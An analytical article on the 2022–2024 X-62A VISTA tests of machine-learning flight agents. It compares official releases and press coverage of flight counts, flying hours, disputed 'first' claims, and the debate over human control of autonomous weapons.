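In ACE's 2023 dogfights against a crewed F-16, the AI agent did not have to find its opponent. The two aircraft exchanged data throughout, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. Chase Kohler, a spokesman at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that humans had locked on to the targets in those fights, whereas in HAVE HEAT the AI did so itself.

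The 27 intercepts show that an agent could turn real sensor data into successful manoeuvres, but they leave its reliability uncertain. Lockheed Martin did not say how many attempts failed. Suppose that the agent made exactly 27 attempts and that all of them succeeded. The highest failure rate p that would still give such a run a 5% chance is:

(1 − p)²⁷ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.105

Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could therefore still be about one in ten. The published accounts also omit how far away the T-38 was and how hard it tried to escape.

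An intercept is only the first part of a long-range fight. In HAVE HEAT, the agent tracked a real aircraft and flew into a position to attack it, while AACO's agents had fought a complete but simulated engagement. A different team built the HAVE HEAT agent more than three years later, so its success is weak evidence about whether AACO's 2022 agents could have used a real sensor.

The next addition to the X-62A is a radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, which can measure distance directly. Kohler expected installation, ground tests and some limited flights to be finished by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests in early 2027.

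## The February 2023 announcement and how the flights were reported

Breaking Defense was the first to report the flights, in January 2023, about a month before the official announcement. Its reporter had visited Edwards on 30 November, while the team was running ground tests for flights planned to start the next day. The first flight was delayed until 9 December, and an Edwards spokesman would say only that the flights happened "when all parties were ready to execute".

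The article already included a comment Hefron had emailed on 17 December about the lack of major problems and the differences from simulation. DARPA's release eight weeks later contained nothing more specific about how the agents had performed.

### Three releases on one day

The Air Force, DARPA and Lockheed Martin each published a release on 13 February 2023. Edwards AFB credited both programmes and wrote mostly about how quickly engineers could test and revise agents on the X-62A. It did not name Lockheed Martin or the companies behind ACE's agents, and it attributed several quotes to unnamed officials. The Air Force Research Laboratory published the same text with one addition, a quote from its commander, Major General Heather Pringle, calling the flights "a historic first".

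The Air Force had a practical reason to stress speed. It was planning the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that would fly alongside crewed fighters, and Breaking Defense reported that the programme could begin as early as fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *AI agents take control of modified F-16 fighter jet*, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had said that ACE's progress contributed to the decision to pursue these drones. Time on the X-62A was also limited. Major General Evan Dertien, commander of the Air Force Test Center, had said in September 2022 that the aircraft was "booked solid" and that he wanted more like it.

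DARPA wrote about the move from simulation to a real aircraft. It named the four developers, mentioned the safety pilot and described ACE's flights as part of a broader test with the Air Force Research Laboratory, but did not mention AACO by name. It also described work on trust that the other two releases left out. At the University of Iowa, test pilots had flown L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that measured their physiological responses. Researchers used these measurements to help judge whether a pilot trusted an AI to handle a dogfight while the pilot managed the larger battle. DARPA planned follow-up trust flights in the X-62A for later in 2023.

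Lockheed Martin wrote about the aircraft and the equipment it had supplied. It credited the Test Pilot School and Calspan but left out DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the agents' developers and the two people on board. It was the only one of the three to give a flying time, but it did not say how many flights there had been, which caused much of the later confusion.

### Dates, flights and hours

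The published figures cover different things, and some of them conflict:

| Account | Dates in December 2022 | Flights | Flying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking Defense | First flight on the 9th, count as of the 16th | About 8 for ACE, roughly 6 for AACO | Not given |
| Edwards AFB | 1st to 16th | 12 | Not given |
| DARPA | "Early December", over several days | "Multiple", ACE only | Not given |
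| Popular Science, quoting Hefron | December | "Several", ACE only | About 1.5 hours per sortie |
| Lockheed Martin | December | "A series of tests" | More than 17 hours |

The start dates may differ because the Air Force gave the dates of the whole test period, including the days when the aircraft stayed on the ground. The team had planned to begin on 1 December, and none of these accounts describes a flight between the 1st and the 8th, but the Air Force has not confirmed this explanation.

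The number of flights is harder to settle. Breaking Defense's figures add up to about 14, two more than the Air Force's. Both of its figures were approximate, and each could have been one too high. Some sorties may instead have carried agents from both programmes, so that each programme counted them. The Air Force may also have left out flights in which no agent took control. We can't choose between these explanations without a flight log.

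The dates make 12 flights slightly more likely than 14. There were six weekdays from Friday 9 December to Friday 16 December, and Cotting had said he could fly the aircraft twice a day. Two flights each weekday would make 12, while 14 would have required weekend flying or a third flight on some days.

Lockheed Martin's figure also fits 12 flights:

17 hours ÷ 12 flights ≈ 1 hour 25 minutes per flight

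This is close to the hour and a half that Hefron gave for ACE's sorties. With 14 flights, the average would be about 1 hour 13 minutes. The 17 hours therefore look like the X-62A's total flying time across the campaign. They probably don't cover ACE alone, because eight sorties of an hour and a half would total only 12 hours.

Total flying time is longer than time under AI control, because it includes take-offs, landings, set-up and system checks. No published account gives the agents' total time in control. The only figure for a single developer is the 82 minutes reported for Shield AI. If that was its agent's total time in control, and the other three developers' agents had about as long, ACE's agents flew for about five and a half hours out of roughly 12. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show that the agents' time in control could be far below 17 hours.

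### One agent, one long flight

Lockheed Martin wrote in its release that "an artificial intelligence agent" had flown the X-62A, and later referred to "the 17-plus hour flight by an AI agent". The second phrase describes a single flight by a single agent, and readers who saw only this release had little reason to doubt it. A 17-hour flight in an F-16 would require repeated refuelling in the air, and two people would have to stay strapped into their seats throughout.

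The mistake is clearest in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence flies fighter jet for 17 hours straight in aviation first*. The word "straight" does not appear in Lockheed Martin's release, so the newspaper turned an ambiguous phrase into a definite error. The Hill's *AI flies F-16-inspired jet for 17 hours in first test with tactical* (2023) stayed closer to the release but still reported that the aircraft "made the flight in December". The trade publication Aerospace Testing International also repeated the "17-plus hour flight" almost word for word.

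Other outlets combined the releases and assigned the hours to the wrong programme. *Aviation milestone* (Best, 2023), published by Fox News, credited all 17 hours to one ACE algorithm, which left out AACO and at least three of ACE's four developers. It also quoted Hefron on "multiple sorties", which is evidence against a single flight. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, in Aviation Week, correctly reported four sets of algorithms but placed ACE's tests within "a 17-hr. period", although DARPA had said they took several days.

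Science Times (2023), citing the Daily Mail, made a more serious error when it reported that the jet had completed launches, landings and fights without human intervention. This made the agents look much more capable than they were. A pilot flew the aircraft to the right altitude and speed before an agent took over, and none of the three releases mentioned an AI take-off or landing.

Several outlets got the main facts right. FlightGlobal reported 12 flights, both programmes and more than 17 hours of flight time, and attributed the claim of a first to Lockheed Martin. ABC7, a Los Angeles television station, was the most careful about the hours, reporting that the jet had stayed in the air for more than 17 hours over a dozen flights, which doesn't imply that an AI was flying the whole time. Popular Science wrote that AI had flown the jet "for periods of time", and DefenseScoop pointed out that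 DARPA had not explained how the flights differed from simulation.

Even good reports understated the number of agents. The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023) drew on the Air Force, DARPA and Breaking Defense, and mentioned the safety pilots, but it referred to "two AI agents" and treated each of the two programmes as a single agent. FlightGlobal similarly wrote of two algorithms. ACE alone had flown software from four developers, and the Air Force had used the plural when describing each programme's software.

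### Which "first" was it?

Officials and companies claimed different firsts for these flights. Lockheed Martin made the broadest claim, that this was "the first time AI engaged on a tactical aircraft". The company did not define AI, and its earlier work on the same F-16 makes the claim doubtful.

In 2015, in a project called Have Raider I, the aircraft automatically joined up with a lead aircraft and flew in formation with it. Lockheed Martin (2017) reported that the trailing aircraft also flew a ground-attack mission and then rejoined the leader. In Have Raider II, the company's software planned and carried out a strike while conditions changed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Military Drones Can Now Deal With Threats on Their Own* reports that the testers told the aircraft about a simulated missile site during the flight. The software changed the route to avoid the site and continued the attack.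 The testers then cut the aircraft's data link and added more missile sites and targets.

Computer scientists have long treated planning of this kind as part of AI. By that definition, AI had flown this aircraft years before December 2022. Lockheed Martin's claim is easier to defend if AI means machine learning, because neither account of Have Raider describes software that had learned its behaviour from data or practice.

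The Skyborg programme raises a similar problem for any claim about tactical aircraft in general. According to C4ISRNET's *The Air Force's first Skyborg autonomous drone prototype made its first flight* (2021), Skyborg software flew an uncrewed Kratos UTAP-22 Mako for two hours and ten minutes on 29 April 2021. The software followed navigation commands, reacted to geofences (virtual boundaries) and kept within the aircraft's limits. The caption to the official U.S. Air Force photograph *Skyborg ACS first flight* calls the Mako a "tactical unmanned vehicle". However, the Mako was not a fighter, and neither account mentions machine learning.

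A U-2 spy plane had carried a system that did learn, called ARTUµ, on a reconnaissance mission on 15 December 2020. ARTUµ had trained on more than half a million simulated runs. It controlled the sensors and handled tactical navigation, and its main task was to find enemy missile launchers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said that this put AI "safely in command of a U.S. military system for the first time", but the pilot still controlled the aircraft's flight.

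Software flew the aircraft in Have Raider and Skyborg, but the accounts do not mention machine learning. The U-2's software had learned its task, but a human flew the plane. In 2024, Valpiani, then the Test Pilot School's commandant, called the December 2022 flights the first use of machine-learning agents "to control the flight path of fighter aircraft" in MeriTalk's *USAF, DARPA Hail First-Ever AI-Fueled Aerial Dogfight*. The earlier flights described here are consistent with his claim.

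The distinction matters to engineers because a trained network is harder to inspect than written rules. According to The War Zone, Valpiani said in a 2024 DARPA video that there was no civil or military process for certifying machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems.

Hefron made a narrower claim, telling Popular Science that AI had for the first time controlled a fighter "performing within visual range (WVR) maneuvering". This claim also holds, since neither Have Raider nor Skyborg involved dogfighting. However, it applies only to ACE, because AACO's agents fought at long range. Breaking Defense did not say which programme's agent made the first flight on 9 December, so the public record does not identify the first learned agent to fly the X-62A.

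Later tests were also reported as firsts. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) refers to dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. IET's *US Air Force flies F-16 with AI pilot for first time* is about the standard F-16 that DARPA later converted, so its headline is true only if the X-62A does not count as an F-16.

### Why later accounts point to 2023

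In April 2024, Hefron called 2023 the year that ACE "made machine learning a reality in the air", although its agents had flown in December 2022. Kohler reported that Kendall also dated the breakthrough to 2023. The occasion may explain the emphasis on 2023, since the ACE team had been a finalist for the 2023 Collier Trophy, an American aerospace award for achievements demonstrated during the previous year. The dogfights against a crewed aircraft, a harder test than the December flights, had also taken place in 2023.

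DARPA's *ACE*, a page on the programme's timeline, places "all demonstrations of autonomous combat maneuvers" in 2023 and 2024. Read literally, this contradicts the Air Force's release, in which ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents in December 2022. DARPA may have meant only manoeuvres against real aircraft, but it does not explain this on the page. The February 2023 releases are better evidence for the date because they appeared within two months of the flights and agree with Breaking Defense's contemporary reporting.

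### Weapons and human control

Few reports of the announcement discussed whether a machine should be allowed to use weapons. The Debrief's *AI-Controlled Fighter Jet Takes Flight, Marking an Unprecedented Breakthrough in Autonomous Aviation* raised the ethics of autonomous weapons in two sentences and asked whether the public would support them. The Hill, the Washington Examiner, FlightGlobal and DefenseScoop did not mention the subject. In Popular Science, Andrew Metrick expressed practical doubts rather than ethical ones.

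Alongside its concern, The Debrief reported the Defense Department's assurance that both programmes were meant to assist pilots, not to remove them from the cockpit. This was only partly true. ACE was meant to free pilots to manage the larger battle, but the Air Force's release also mentioned new uncrewed aircraft. Five months later, AACO's agents flew the Valkyrie, which has no cockpit. Lockheed Martin wrote that its AI systems "keep people in control", but did not say which decisions people would still make.

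Officials gave a fuller answer in 2024, when The War Zone reported that the US military insisted a human would always be somewhere in the loop when it used autonomous weapons. It added that people still disagreed about where, and that the human's place would probably change over time. A human who approves each shot has much more control than one who approves a mission and then watches.

In the other part of the answer, a speaker in DARPA's 2024 video said that the agents had not broken the training rules, which "codify the airman safety and ethical norms". This is useful evidence that learned agents can stay within limits that people set. But these rules are for mock combat, where everyone knows who the opponent is and nobody fires a real weapon, so an agent could follow all of them and still misidentify an aircraft in a war.

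In May 2024, Kendall flew in the X-62A while an AI controlled it in a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), he said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. His confidence came from watching it manoeuvre for an hour. Neither that flight nor the December 2022 flights, which used simulated weapons and opponents, required an AI agent to decide whether an unknown aircraft was a legitimate target.
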